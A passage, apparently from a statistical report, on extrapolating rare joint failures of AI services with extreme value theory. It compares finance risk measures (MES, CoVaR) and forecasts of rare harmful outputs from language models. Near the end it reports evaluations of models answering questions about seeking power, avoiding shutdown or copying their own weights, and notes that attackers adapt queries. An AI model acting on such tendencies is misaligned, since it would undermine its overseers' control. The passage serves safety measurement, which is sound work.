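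The usual remedy is a Hill plot, which graphs the estimate of η against k, the number of exceedances used. In a well-behaved plot, as Drees and Müller describe it, the estimate fluctuates heavily at first, then stays fairly stable, and finally drifts steadily up or down as bias dominates. The analyst chooses a value from the stable stretch. For 588 Danish fire insurance claims with losses of at least a million kroner to both the building and its contents, Drees and Müller chose k = 200 and got η = 0.76, with a 95 percent interval from 0.66 to 0.87. The corresponding threshold was roughly the 53 percent level of those claims, far below what most people would call a tail, although the million-kroner cut-off had already removed the small fires.

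They also devised a direct check of the power law. Inside the region used to estimate η, they compare many pairs of counts, one from a set of claims and the other from a shrunken copy of that set. If the law holds, the logarithm of each pair's ratio should be close to the value η predicts, and about 5 percent of these logarithms should fall outside their 95 percent bands. For the fire claims, 2.5 percent fell outside.

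Their second data set contains 7,675 American medical claims with large hospital charges and large other charges. With k = 1,000, the estimate of η was 0.59 and 4.9 percent of the points fell outside their bands. With k = 3,800, the estimate was 0.55, which is not significantly different, but 46 percent of the points fell outside. A stable estimate of η is therefore weak evidence that the power law holds. Even the small difference between 0.59 and 0.55 would change a hundredfold extrapolation by a factor of 1.8.

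The fire claims also allow a comparison with plain counting. These are the estimated chances that both losses exceed a given amount:

| Both losses above | Power law | Observed | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million kroner | 12.5% | 12.6% | 6.4% |
| 10 million | 3.5% | 3.4% | 0.96% |
| 20 million | 0.75% | 0.34% | 0.10% |

The first two rows are reassuring, but they lie well inside the data. The observed figure in the last row comes from two fires, and its 95 percent interval runs from 0.04 to 1.22 percent, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the extrapolation. The interval for the power-law estimate is much narrower, 0.49 to 1.16 percent, but only because its calculation assumes that the power law holds.

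Dutang and colleagues tested how often such intervals contain the truth. They simulated samples of 1,000 pairs from a distribution with η = 0.5 and estimated a joint probability of 1 in 10,000, using a bias-corrected estimator. The nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true probability in 91 to 94 percent of samples when the estimator used the 200 largest values of T, but in only 66 to 74 percent when it used the 600 largest. With the 800 largest, the figure rose to about 98 percent. An analyst with a single real sample cannot see how this figure changes with the number of values used.

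Leonelli and Gamerman (2026), in *Self-thresholding angular-radial models of extremal dependence*, criticise fixing the threshold in advance because the resulting intervals leave out the uncertainty about where the tail begins. They use a Bayesian model that estimates the threshold along with the other parameters and gives a probability for each type of dependence. For fine particles and ozone at a station in Beijing, they find a 96 percent probability of asymptotic independence. This seems a better way to report the uncertainty than choosing a single k. The underlying difficulty remains, though, because in their simulations the model was slow to distinguish asymptotic dependence from strong asymptotic independence, as theory predicts.

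### Slow convergence

The rule drops the ratio of slowly varying factors, and for some distributions that ratio approaches 1 very slowly. For the Gaussian pair with correlation 0.5, the joint probability is 0.0122 at the 5 percent level and, by numerical integration, 0.000021 at the 1-in-2,000 level. Extrapolating from the 5 percent level with the rule and the correct η of 0.75 gives 0.000026, which is 25 percent too high.

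In practice, the operator would not know the correct η. At the 5 percent level, the Hill estimator would average about 0.71 for this pair even with unlimited data, because the joint probability falls a little faster there than farther out. Using 0.71 gives an estimate of 0.000019, about a tenth too low. The two errors partly cancel, and both are small compared with the sampling error, which is a factor of nearly four.

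The estimates are worse for other pairs. Hill estimates in Draisma and colleagues' simulations were biased downward for the logistic extreme-value pair, which has η = 1. If the true η is 1 and the estimate is 0.85, a hundredfold extrapolation gives less than half the true joint rate.

An underestimate is the more dangerous mistake in a safety case, and it seems to be the more common one with this method. In Draisma and colleagues' test with a true probability of 1 in 100,000, extrapolating with an estimated η underestimated the probability for the Gaussian pair and, slightly, for the Morgenstern pair. Assuming η = 1 overestimated it for both, by a wide margin for the Morgenstern pair. When the pair was asymptotically dependent, assuming η = 1 was correct and also gave less scattered estimates.

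Tests in which the analysts don't know the answer are rare. Richards, Alotaibi and colleagues (2023) describe one in *Modern extreme value statistics for Utopian extremes*, a 2023 competition in which seven teams used simulated data to estimate extreme probabilities far beyond the range of the samples. The organisers knew the true values. *Modeling Extreme Events* (2024) reports that one team's estimates of the joint probabilities were reasonably close but too low in both scenarios. The team had treated clusters of variables as independent of each other when they were slightly dependent, and the result shows how neglecting even a little dependence lowers a joint estimate. It is only weak evidence about the power-law rule, because the team used a different method.

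### A few wrong records

The Hill estimator gives the most weight to the most extreme days, so a few faulty records can dominate it. Suppose η is 0.75 and a logging fault adds eight days on which both scores take their highest values in the record. Those eight days, fewer than one in a thousand, would push the estimate of η to about 1.1. Because η cannot exceed 1, the operator would presumably use 1, and the estimated rate would rise from 1.3 to about 6 joint failures a year.

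Dutang and colleagues designed their estimator partly for this problem. It gives less weight to observations that fit the model badly, and a tuning parameter sets how much less. In simulated samples of 1,000 with artificial outliers, the version without this protection typically broke down once outliers made up 2 or 3 percent of the sample. With a moderate setting, the estimator usually broke down at between 4 and 8 percent. But a real double disaster also looks like an outlier, so the estimator would give less weight to the event the operator is worried about. Someone therefore has to investigate what happened on the days that look like outliers.

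### Days that are not independent

The standard errors above assume that service-days are independent, which is doubtful for hospitals because a flu wave lasts for weeks and strains many regions at once. If joint exceedances tend to come in pairs, 80 of them provide roughly as much information as 40 independent ones. The standard error of η then rises from 0.08 to 0.12, and the 95 percent interval for the yearly number widens from 0.22–3.8 to about 0.08–5.4.

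Statisticians measure this clustering with the extremal index, which Ferreira (2018) describes as the tendency of extreme values to occur in groups. It equals 1 when extremes tend to occur alone, and its inverse is roughly the average cluster size. Applied work often ignores this clustering. Dutang and colleagues illustrate their method on 422 records from 173 Australian insurers over six years and say they ignore any dependence over time. Cai and Musta treat each day of rain as a separate observation, although a wet spell can last several days.

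Draisma and colleagues had sea measurements taken every three hours, but they kept only the highest value of each variable in each storm, which made the observations nearly independent. The operator could do the same by merging consecutive bad days into episodes. But the unit of exposure would then be an episode, which could count as a joint failure even if triage failed on Monday and dispatch on Thursday. That would be a problem if the two harms make each other worse only when they happen at the same time.

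The expected number of joint failures is 1.3 a year however they cluster across regions, because expected values add whether or not the failures are independent. But if all 200 regions run the same model, that average could come from a single failure in most years or from thirteen regions failing on the same day once a decade.

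## The conditional risk measures used in finance

A joint rate measures how often triage and dispatch fail together. A planner deciding how many spare ambulances to hold for days of bad triage also needs to know how bad dispatch will be on those days. Economists ask the same question about banks, and their measures MES, CoVaR and CoES all describe the size of one loss given that another is extreme.

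Suppose the triage service is in distress and the dispatch score is the loss we want to measure. Let V(p) be the dispatch score's level-p threshold, which finance calls its value at risk.

- The marginal expected shortfall, MES(p), is the average dispatch score on days when triage passes its level p.
- CoVaR(p) is the score that dispatch exceeds with probability p on those same days.
- The conditional expected shortfall, CoES(p), is the average dispatch score on days when triage passes its level p and dispatch also exceeds CoVaR(p).

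In the operator's record, triage passes its 5 percent level on 500 days. MES is the average dispatch score over those 500 days, CoVaR is the score that dispatch exceeds on 25 of them, and CoES is the average dispatch score over those 25 days. Swapping the roles of triage and dispatch generally changes all three measures, but the joint rate stays the same.

Adrian and Brunnermeier defined CoVaR conditional on a bank's loss exactly equalling its value at risk. Girardi and Ergün later widened the condition to losses at or beyond that value. Mainik and Schaanning (2012), in *On dependence consistency of CoVaR and some other systemic risk measures*, show that the original CoVaR can fall as dependence increases. For a standard Gaussian pair with correlation ρ, it equals (ρ + √(1 − ρ²)) × V(p). This rises with the correlation up to ρ = 0.71 and then falls, so a perfectly dependent pair has the same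 CoVaR as an independent one. In their simulation with ρ = 0.9, losses exceeded the original CoVaR in 25 percent of distressed cases rather than the intended 5 percent. We use the wider definition from here on, because under it CoVaR always rises with the correlation in the Gaussian model.

### A severity at a fixed probability

The triage score exceeds its level-p threshold with probability p, and when it does, the dispatch score exceeds CoVaR(p) with probability p. The joint event therefore has probability p², whatever the dependence between the scores. Stronger dependence only raises the CoVaR threshold.

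At the 5 percent level, p² is 25 days in 10,000. The operator's record has 80 joint exceedances, so the dispatch threshold has to rise above its 5 percent level until only 25 of those days remain. At the 1-in-2,000 level, p² is 1 in 4 million, so across 200 regions the joint event happens about once in 55 years, whether a system's failures almost never coincide or nearly always do. CoVaR would distinguish these two kinds of system by how bad dispatch is in that event.

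MES also doesn't determine how often severe joint failures occur. An MES of 4 could mean that dispatch scores 4 on every day when triage's score is extreme, or that it scores 3 on 99 out of 100 such days and 103 on the remaining day.

The operator can recover a frequency by letting the second probability differ from the first. If dispatch exceeds a chosen severe score with probability q on bad triage days, the joint rate is p × q. When the severe score is V(p), q is the conditional chance χ(p). *Measuring Risk Contagion in Financial Networks with CoVaR* (Das and Fasen-Hartmann, 2023) builds an index on this idea. For CoVaR to grow in step with V(p), the second probability must shrink roughly as p^(1/η − 1), the same rate at which χ(p) falls. The paper's Extreme CoVaR Index equals η/(1 − η), so it contains the same information as η. The index is 1 for independent scores, 3 for η = 0.75 and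 infinite for η = 1.

All three measures are in the units of the score, so the operator can no longer rely on ranks alone. The extrapolations below also require a heavy-tailed dispatch score, meaning that V(p) grows roughly like p^(−γ) as p shrinks, for some positive tail index γ. With γ = 0.4, a threshold exceeded a hundred times less often is 6.3 times as large. These formulas do not apply to a severity score capped at 100, because it has no such tail.

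### How MES grows with the level

Cai and Musta's rule for MES follows from Ledford and Tawn's condition in four steps.

1. The average of a positive quantity is the area under its exceedance curve. MES(p) is therefore the integral, over all x from zero up, of the chance that dispatch exceeds x on a day when triage passes its level p.
2. Measure x in multiples of V(p), so that x = sV(p). Because the tail is heavy, dispatch exceeds sV(p) with probability of about p × s^(−1/γ).
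3. The probability that triage passes level p and dispatch exceeds sV(p) is then about p^(1/η) × c(1, s^(−1/γ)). Dividing by p gives the conditional chance.
4. Integrating over s gives MES(p) ≈ V(p) × p^(1/η − 1) × a constant. Since V(p) grows like p^(−γ), making the triage level d times rarer gives

MES(p/d) ≈ MES(p) × d^(γ + 1 − 1/η)

Extreme dispatch scores grow by a factor of d^γ, but the chance of getting one on a bad triage day shrinks by a factor of d^(1/η − 1), so MES grows by a factor of d^(γ + 1 − 1/η). With γ = 0.4 and d = 100, MES grows 6.3 times if η = 1, 3.8 times if η = 0.9 and only 1.4 times if η = 0.75. A planner who assumed asymptotic dependence (η = 1) when η was 0.75 would hold more than four times the reserve that the rule implies.

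The rule requires a positive exponent, so γ must exceed 1/η − 1. Under asymptotic independence, dispatch scores are ordinary on most days when triage scores are extreme, and they contribute a roughly constant amount to MES. The formula omits that amount, which is harmless in the limit if the contribution from extreme dispatch scores keeps growing. With a negative exponent, the formula would imply that MES shrinks towards zero, which is impossible when ordinary dispatch scores have a positive average.

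A positive exponent can still be too small for the limit to be of much use. In the shared-Pareto pair described earlier, where a fault in the shared model has a slightly lighter tail than the problems private to each service, γ is 0.4 and η is 0.75, so the exponent is 0.067. An exact calculation gives an MES of 2.74 at the 5 percent level and 3.96 at the 1-in-2,000 level, a ratio of 1.45. The rule gives a ratio of 1.36, which is close partly by luck, because 44 percent of MES at the 1-in-2,000 level still comes from days when only the private triage problem was extreme and dispatch was mostly normal. The contribution from shared faults would not reach ten times the rest until p was around 1 in 10¹⁷.

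The rule is also sensitive to errors in η. Even if γ were known to be 0.4, the operator's interval for η, 0.59 to 0.91, would mean that a hundredfold extrapolation could multiply MES by anything from a quarter to four. At that γ, the exponent is negative for any η below 0.71, and the rule fails.

### MES in simulations and in Dutch rainfall

Cai and Musta need three estimates from the data: the average loss on the k days when the other variable was worst, a Hill estimate of γ, and a rank-based estimate of η. Their simulations mentioned earlier drew 500 samples of 5,000 observations from each of two distributions and used k = 200 throughout. One distribution was the shared-Pareto pair, and the other was a mixture that draws both losses from a single shared variable half the time and from two independent variables otherwise. Both have γ = 0.4 and η = 0.75.

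The most extreme level they tried was 1 in 50,000, but the true exponent was so small that even this 2,000-fold extrapolation should raise MES by a factor of only about 1.7. A pair whose MES grows quickly would test the method differently.

In the large-sample theorem, the error in the average over the k worst days dominates as the sample grows, and the errors in γ and η become negligible. The theorem requires (n/k)^(1/2 − 1/(2η)) × ln d to be close to zero, but in the simulation it is about 3 at the level with one expected exceedance. Errors in γ and η therefore still matter at this sample size, and a confidence interval based on the theorem alone would probably be too narrow.

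For the Dutch stations, they estimated how much rain to expect at Cabauw on a day when Rotterdam's rainfall exceeds its 50-year or 100-year level. The estimates were 41.6 mm and 45.5 mm, respectively. Doubling the return period adds only 9 percent because the exponent is small: 0.128, based on estimates of 0.326 for γ and 0.835 for η.

That exponent depends heavily on γ. Cai and Musta cite earlier estimates of γ, 0.108 for daily rainfall in the Netherlands and 0.066 for the southwest of England, as evidence that Dutch rain has a heavy tail. With η = 0.835, the rule requires γ above 0.198. If γ were 0.108, the exponent would be −0.09, and the formula would predict less rain at Cabauw on Rotterdam's 100-year days than on its 50-year days. Both cited estimates are positive, like Cai and Musta's own, but they are too low for the method to work at these stations unless η were above about 0.90.

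### Two ways to extrapolate CoVaR

CoVaR(p) is also a threshold of the dispatch score, and the score passes it less often than V(p) when the two scores are positively associated. Nolde, Zhou and Zhou (2022), in *An Extreme Value Approach to CoVaR Estimation*, express this with an adjustment factor, written here as ξ, where CoVaR(p) = V(pξ). If the scores are independent, ξ is 1. Zhong and Hou (2025), in *Nonparametric Inference for Extreme CoVaR and CoES*, show that, under mild conditions on the distribution, a unique ξ below 1 exists exactly when the probability that both scores pass level p is above p². The operator's record meets this condition at the 5 percent level.

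Nolde and colleagues assumed asymptotic dependence. Two papers from 2026 extend the approach to asymptotic independence, starting from the same equation. Triage passes level p and dispatch passes level pξ with probability p². By Ledford and Tawn's condition, this probability is also about p^(1/η) × c(1, ξ), so

c(1, ξ) ≈ p^(2 − 1/η)

Wang and colleagues solve this equation by choosing a parametric family for c. They count joint exceedances over several rectangles of thresholds and choose the parameters that best reproduce those counts. The fitted c gives η because c is homogeneous of order 1/η. Solving the equation gives ξ. CoVaR is then approximately ξ^(−γ) × V(p), with γ from the Hill estimator.

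The CoVaR estimate depends considerably on the family chosen for c. With η = 0.75 and the operator's 80 joint days, the dispatch threshold that leaves 25 of those days is about the 1-in-114 level if c has the product form of the Gaussian pair, and about the 1-in-48 level if c has the form of the shared-Pareto pair. With γ = 0.4, the CoVaR is 41 percent larger under the Gaussian form than under the shared-Pareto form.

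The published procedure also discards some of the information in the count. The fit includes a free constant for the overall frequency of joint exceedances, but the final equation replaces this constant with the value built into the family. With the product form and η = 0.75, that value implies 184 joint days at the 5 percent level, regardless of how many the operator actually counted.

Zhong avoids a parametric family by assuming that c(1, y) is roughly proportional to y when y is small. Then ξ is proportional to p^(2 − 1/η). When p becomes d times rarer, pξ becomes d^(3 − 1/η) times rarer, which gives

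CoVaR(p/d) ≈ CoVaR(p) × d^(γ(3 − 1/η))

The starting value can be taken directly from the record as the dispatch score exceeded on 25 of the 500 bad triage days. With γ = 0.4 and d = 100, CoVaR grows by a factor of 6.3 for η = 0.5, the same factor as V(p), by 21.5 for η = 0.75, and by 40 for η = 1. CoVaR grows much faster than MES because its joint event becomes d² times rarer. For CoES, Zhong either multiplies CoVaR by 1/(1 − γ), the limiting ratio of CoES to CoVaR, or extrapolates an average from the intermediate level with the exponent used for CoVaR.

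The two simulation studies tested very different levels. Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 samples of 5,000 and estimated CoVaR at the 5 percent level. Each sample should contain 250 distressed days and 12 or 13 joint events, so for most purposes this is interpolation. With k = 1,000, their estimates were on average 19 to 23 percent too high for one model and 6 to 8 percent too high for the other. A naive estimate from the ordered data was 53 to 63 percent too high for the first model and 14 to 16 percent too high for the second. All their simulated pairs had η between 0.52 and 0.55, barely above independence, so the study provides little evidence about strongly associated failures.

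Zhong tested the 1 percent and 0.1 percent levels. The 0.1 percent level is truly extreme, since 5,000 observations are expected to contain only five distressed cases and 0.005 joint events. With that sample size, the root mean square relative error of the extrapolated CoVaR was 8 to 10 percent at the 1 percent level and 14 to 15 percent at the 0.1 percent level. With 500 observations, it was 20 to 21 percent and 31 to 35 percent. These are good results, but Zhong chose the numbers of tail observations that minimised the error against the known true value. An analyst with real data cannot do this and should expect larger errors.

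### The slope of c at the axis

Both 2026 papers prove their results assuming that c(1, y) has a positive, finite slope at y = 0. This means a bad triage day must make all very extreme dispatch scores more frequent by about the same factor. The assumption holds for some dependence models, such as Zhong's first simulated model, where c is proportional to one level times the cube root of the other and the slope in the relevant direction is positive and finite.

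It fails for the Gaussian pair, where c(1, y) = y^(1/(1+ρ)) has infinite slope at zero for any positive correlation ρ below 1. Heavy-tailed losses do not help. Das and Fasen-Hartmann combine Gaussian dependence with Pareto-like tails and obtain the same product form.

The correct exponent for the Gaussian pair takes only a few lines to derive, ignoring slowly varying factors:

1. Let z be the level-p threshold of a standard normal score. The chance of exceeding a multiple az is then about p^(a²).
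2. On a day when triage passes z, its score is probably only just above z, so dispatch is roughly normal with mean ρz and standard deviation √(1 − ρ²), as before.
3. To exceed a threshold with probability p, dispatch has to be about z standard deviations above that mean. CoVaR is therefore about (ρ + √(1 − ρ²)) × z, which matches Mainik and Schaanning's exact formula for the original definition.
4. On an ordinary day, dispatch exceeds that value with probability of about p raised to the power (ρ + √(1 − ρ²))², which equals 1 + 2ρ√(1 − ρ²). Since this probability is pξ, the adjustment factor ξ is about p^(2ρ√(1 − ρ²)).

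For ρ = 0.5, the exponent is 0.87, whereas 2 − 1/η gives 0.67. The derivation holds for correlations up to about 0.71. Above that, the exponent stays at 1 because dispatch scores as extreme as CoVaR occur mostly on days when the triage score is far past z.

Knowing the right c would not solve the problem either. Substituting the Gaussian c into Wang and colleagues' equation gives an exponent of 2ρ, or 1 for ρ = 0.5. The function c describes two levels that shrink in fixed proportion. But ξ shrinks to zero, so the dispatch level moves out of the region where the approximation is reliable.

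The shared-Pareto pair fails in the opposite direction. Its c(1, y) is y^(4/3), which has zero slope at the axis, and the exponent of ξ is 0.5. The next table compares the two pairs with Zhong's rule at η = 0.75 and γ = 0.4. The last column shows how much CoVaR grows from the 5 percent level to the 1-in-2,000 level, calculated numerically for the two pairs.

| | Slope at the axis | Limiting exponent of ξ | Growth in CoVaR |
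|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong's rule | positive and finite | 0.67 | 21.5 times |
| Gaussian pair, ρ = 0.5 | infinite | 0.87 | 28 times |
| Shared-Pareto pair | zero | 0.50 | 15 times |

The rule would give a value 23 percent too low for the Gaussian pair and 43 percent too high for the shared-Pareto pair, even if it started from the correct CoVaR at the 5 percent level. Neither error comes from sampling, so more data at the same intermediate level would not reduce it. For the Gaussian pair, ξ falls from 0.127 to 0.0031 over this range, which corresponds to an average exponent of 0.81. Even the correct limiting exponent would therefore be somewhat inaccurate at levels that matter in practice.

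The papers' simulations include such violations. Zhong acknowledges that the slope is zero in a third model, the mixture that Cai and Musta also used. CoVaR errors were only slightly larger there than for the other models, though choosing the tail observations by comparison with the true value may have hidden some of the bias. The typical CoES error was 21 percent at the 0.1 percent level with 5,000 observations, compared with about 15 percent for the other two models. This is probably because the shared variable, which causes most of the joint extremes in this model, has a lighter tail than the loss as a whole, which makes the multiplier 1/(1 − γ) too large.

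Both of Wang and colleagues' models break the slope assumption, one with zero slope and the other with infinite slope. The violation they report is of a different assumption, about how fast the joint probability approaches its limit, and in only one of the models. Their method still beat the naive estimator for both models, which suggests that the slope assumption matters little at the 5 percent level with weak dependence. A hundredfold extrapolation relies on it much more.

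### Results for American stocks

Wang and colleagues applied their method to daily losses of the S&P 500 index and 15 financial institutions from 2000 to 2021. A test rejected asymptotic independence for four institutions. They treated the other eleven as asymptotically independent and forecast the index's CoVaR at the 5 percent level one day ahead. The product form for c scored better than the alternative for all eleven, but Wang and colleagues did not compare either form with a method from outside the paper.

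Nolde and colleagues had earlier used nearly the same data and reached the opposite conclusion about dependence. They estimated the limiting conditional chance χ at 0.16 to 0.45 for 14 institutions, with standard errors of about 0.02, and judged all of them asymptotically dependent on the index. The two studies also rank the firms differently. In the earlier study, JPMorgan had the strongest dependence and Humana the weakest. The later study treated JPMorgan as one of eleven asymptotically independent firms and rejected asymptotic independence for Humana and three others.

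Differences in how the two groups prepared the data may explain much of this. Both first removed changes in volatility over time so that calm and turbulent days could be compared. Wang and colleagues also removed the changing correlation between each firm and the index, a step they note Nolde and colleagues had avoided because it weakened tail dependence. Wang and colleagues' forecast formula then rescales the result by the index's volatility but doesn't restore the correlation, so as written it could underestimate how much the index loses when a bank is in distress. The operator would face the same choice when adjusting triage and dispatch scores for flu season. Removing the shared seasonal pattern helps to isolate faults in the model, but patients are affected by both the season and the faults.

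Zhong studied 12 large companies, including IBM, Exxon Mobil, Ford and Boeing, over 1,566 weeks from 1995 to 2024. In this study, CoVaR describes a company's loss when the index is in distress. The estimates of η ranged from 0.79 to 0.86 and those of γ from 0.29 to 0.41. Zhong takes these η values as significant evidence of asymptotic independence. That conclusion seems too strong, because Draisma and colleagues' simulations produced similar estimates for an asymptotically dependent pair.

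At the 1 percent level, the joint event behind CoVaR is expected in 1 of every 10,000 weeks, or about once in 190 years. The estimated CoVaR for Microsoft was a logarithmic loss of 0.29, a fall of 25 percent in a week, and for Boeing it was 0.60, a fall of 45 percent. Falls of this size are plausible in a week of market panic.

At the 0.1 percent level, the joint event is expected about once in a million weeks, or 19,000 years. All 12 companies had an estimated CoVaR above 1 at this level, meaning a loss of more than 63 percent in a week. Boeing's was 3.3, a loss of 96 percent. Thirty years of data cannot confirm or refute such an estimate. The two versions of Zhong's method mostly give similar results at this level, but both use the same exponent, so any error in it would affect both.

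### Estimation error and backtests

Most of the uncertainty in the joint rate came from η, but the single-score tail can matter more for CoVaR. Nolde and colleagues simulated 100 samples from each of five asymptotically dependent distributions and estimated CoVaR at the 5 percent level. For a logistic pair with 2,000 observations, the true CoVaR was 367, and the estimates averaged 446 with a standard deviation of 128. The standard deviation fell to 29 when they used the true γ, but only to about 118 when they used the true adjustment factor instead. They concluded that estimating γ caused most of the bias and variability. Their losses had a very heavy tail, with γ = 1 for this pair, which makes CoVaR estimates especially sensitive to errors in γ.

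The operator's position is different, because the operator has hundreds of days of data to estimate γ but only about 80 to estimate η. Suppose γ is 0.4, estimated from 500 days, and η is 0.75. If Zhong's exponent is correct and the errors in γ and η are independent, large-sample formulas give a 95 percent interval of about a factor of 1.8 either way for a hundredfold extrapolation of CoVaR. The interval for the joint rate was nearly a factor of four. CoVaR looks more precise mainly because it is measured in units of severity, and when γ is 0.4, a fourfold error in rarity becomes only a 1.7-fold error in severity. The interval for MES is also about a factor of four, because an error in η enters its exponent without being multiplied by γ.

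Checking these forecasts against later outcomes is harder than checking an ordinary value at risk, because only distressed days count. Nolde and colleagues made the test easier by using a 2 percent level for the bank and a 5 percent level for the index. Even so, 5,535 days gave only about 111 distressed days and between five and six expected exceedances of CoVaR per bank. Their test rejected one version of the model for five banks, where they observed a single exceedance, but did not reject a competing method with ten exceedances when about six were expected. A forecast that substantially understates the risk could easily pass a test with so few events.

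Forecasts of CoVaR and CoES are also harder to compare than forecasts of an ordinary quantile. For a quantile, some scoring rules give the true value the best average score, so the method with the better long-run score is the better one. Zhong and Hou point out that no such rule exists for CoVaR or CoES alone. A fair comparison has to score them jointly with the value at risk. Otherwise, a method might look better only because of which days it counts as distressed.

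With the standard definition, the operator could not usefully backtest CoVaR at the 1-in-2,000 level, because the expanded service would have 36 or 37 distressed days a year and only 0.018 expected exceedances. If the operator set the second probability at 5 percent, as Nolde and colleagues did, it could expect about two exceedances a year. It would then detect a badly wrong forecast within a few years, provided that the model stayed the same for that long.

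## Severity scores for AI failures

All the estimates so far start from two severity scores for each unit of exposure. Banks and insurers already have such scores because they measure losses in money, but AI failures often have no such scale. For example, He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, score a scenario as 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, although they note that their argument also covers graded assessments. In a record of 10,000 zeros, all the scores are tied, so there are no ranks to compare and no tail to extrapolate.

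The operator therefore has to build a continuous score on which a mild case rates high only if the system came close to the severe harm. Researchers have tried this with language models and, for longer, with road traffic.

### Elicitation probabilities

Jones and colleagues score an input by its elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model's output to it shows a specified bad behaviour. This score is continuous, whereas a single output either shows the behaviour or does not. A harmful request that the model refuses 9,999 times in 10,000 has an elicitation probability of 0.0001. It is much closer to a failure than a request with a probability of one in a billion, even if a short test of both records only refusals.

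If the behaviour is one exact sentence, an analyst can calculate its probability in a single pass, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. That probability excludes the same harmful instructions in different words. To include every wording, the analyst has to sample many outputs for each input and count the harmful ones, which takes far more computation.

With π for the elicitation probability, the score is

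ψ = −log(−log π)

where the logarithms are natural. It rises from −2.6 at one in a million to −1.5 at 1 percent, 0.4 at 50 percent and 4.6 at 99 percent. The score has no upper limit, so extending a straight line in ψ never gives a probability above 1. With a test of 1,000 queries, the forecast has four steps:

1. Calculate ψ for every query and keep the ten highest scores.
2. Match each of these scores with its rarity. The highest is roughly a 1-in-1,000 score, and the tenth highest is roughly a 1-in-100 score.
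3. Fit the line log S = aψ + b by least squares, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ. The slope a is negative.
4. Extend the line. The score that one query in n exceeds is ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a, and exp(−exp(−ψ(n))) converts it back to a probability.

Along such a line, −log π falls by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose that the 1-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of one in a million and the 1-in-1,000 query has one in 10,000. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, so it keeps shrinking by a third:

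| One query in | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (tested) | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

A test with one output per query would almost certainly record no failure here, but according to the line, the worst query in a million has a one-in-fifteen chance of causing one.

The straight line in ψ is an assumption about the shape of the tail. It corresponds to the Gumbel distribution, one of three limiting shapes that extreme value theory allows for the largest of many observations. Jones and colleagues expect this shape by analogy with training, where the logarithm of a model's average loss falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of training effort. Searching through more queries for the worst one is also a kind of optimisation. The analogy makes the line plausible, but the evidence for it has to come from the forecasts.

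### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiment, Jones and colleagues had one model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They scored the queries on two Claude models and their two base models. They then used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast what they call the worst-query risk, the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

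They also forecast the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, and the chance of at least one bad output when each query is sampled once. Their comparison method fits a normal distribution to all the values of ψ (equivalently, a log-normal distribution to −log π), so ordinary queries determine its tail. The next table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, where 1 means a factor of ten.

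| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, misuse | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold, misuse | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one bad output, misuse | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share above a threshold, misaligned actions | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. If that figure and the average error of 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. These errors are less serious than they sound, because the behaviour was producing one exact sentence, which usually had a tiny probability. The average differences between the forecast and true probabilities were all below 0.02.

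The share of queries above a threshold is the more useful forecast for estimating a failure rate. For thresholds that almost no test query had passed, this forecast was off by a factor of about six on average. Averaging the forecasts from many test sets roughly halved the error on the log scale, so about half of the error came from which queries happened to be in the test set. A developer with only one test set would face the full error.

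The line underestimated the worst-query risk in 34 percent of cases, and the log-normal method underestimated it in 72 percent. With the log-normal method, a moderate error in the height of the tail made the estimated frequency wrong by a factor of several thousand, which shows how badly ordinary inputs can predict extreme ones.

In a smaller experiment with a more realistic score, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 outputs for each of 10,000 queries and counted those containing a key term from the harmful answer. The average error for the worst query was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of 1.5. Three-quarters of the time, the forecasts were right about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50 percent. The scores in this experiment were much larger, which makes small relative errors easier to achieve.

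The misaligned actions in the last row of the table were answers to multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown, or copying the model's own weights elsewhere. The inputs were 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that adapt a model to a job such as medical assistant. A model's answers to these questions may predict little about what it does as an agent with real tools.

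In all these experiments, the test queries and the deployment queries came from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the sources differ, and they point out that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. They also never extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would require scoring billions of queries.

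### Where the forecast error comes from

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) splits the error of this forecast into parts due to rank noise, tail curvature, and rare input types missing from the test set.

Rank noise affects the forecast even when the tail is perfectly straight. The forecast treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a 1-in-1,000 score, but that score's true rarity varies randomly and is greater on average, measured on a log scale. The same is true to a lesser degree of the next few scores, so the fitted line rises too fast. When the line is fitted to ten scores and the deployment is 100 times the size of the test, the average forecast for a straight tail equals the worst score expected in a deployment 4.6 times as large as the real one. This probably helps explain why Jones and colleagues saw more overestimates than underestimates.

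Other formulas can remove the bias but not the scatter. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's settings, with 44 test inputs and 891 in deployment, the typical error for a straight tail was equivalent to misjudging the rarity by a factor of about 25. They calculate that no formula using the same ten scores could cut the mean squared error by more than about half.

A straight-line forecast is too high if scores grow more slowly than the line as failures become rarer, and too low if they grow faster.

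A small test can miss a rare type of input that a larger deployment will probably include. One of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments uses a gridworld, a small simulated maze in which an agent has to reach a goal. About 0.15 percent of the layouts contain many traps, and the common layouts contain none. A test of 96 layouts has an 87 percent chance of including no trap layouts, while a deployment of 1,920 layouts has a 94 percent chance of including at least one. So in about four cases out of five, the line describes only layouts without traps, while the worst deployment score comes from a layout with traps.

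The forecast can also be too low on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took some 85,000 prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and scored each by the probability that the model's reply begins with an offensive word. For all eleven models they tested, the forecast from 44 prompts was too low at some deployment sizes. At the worst deployment size for each model, the true probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast, with no clear trend with model size. These ratios are medians over 200 random draws, so one unlucky test set cannot explain them.

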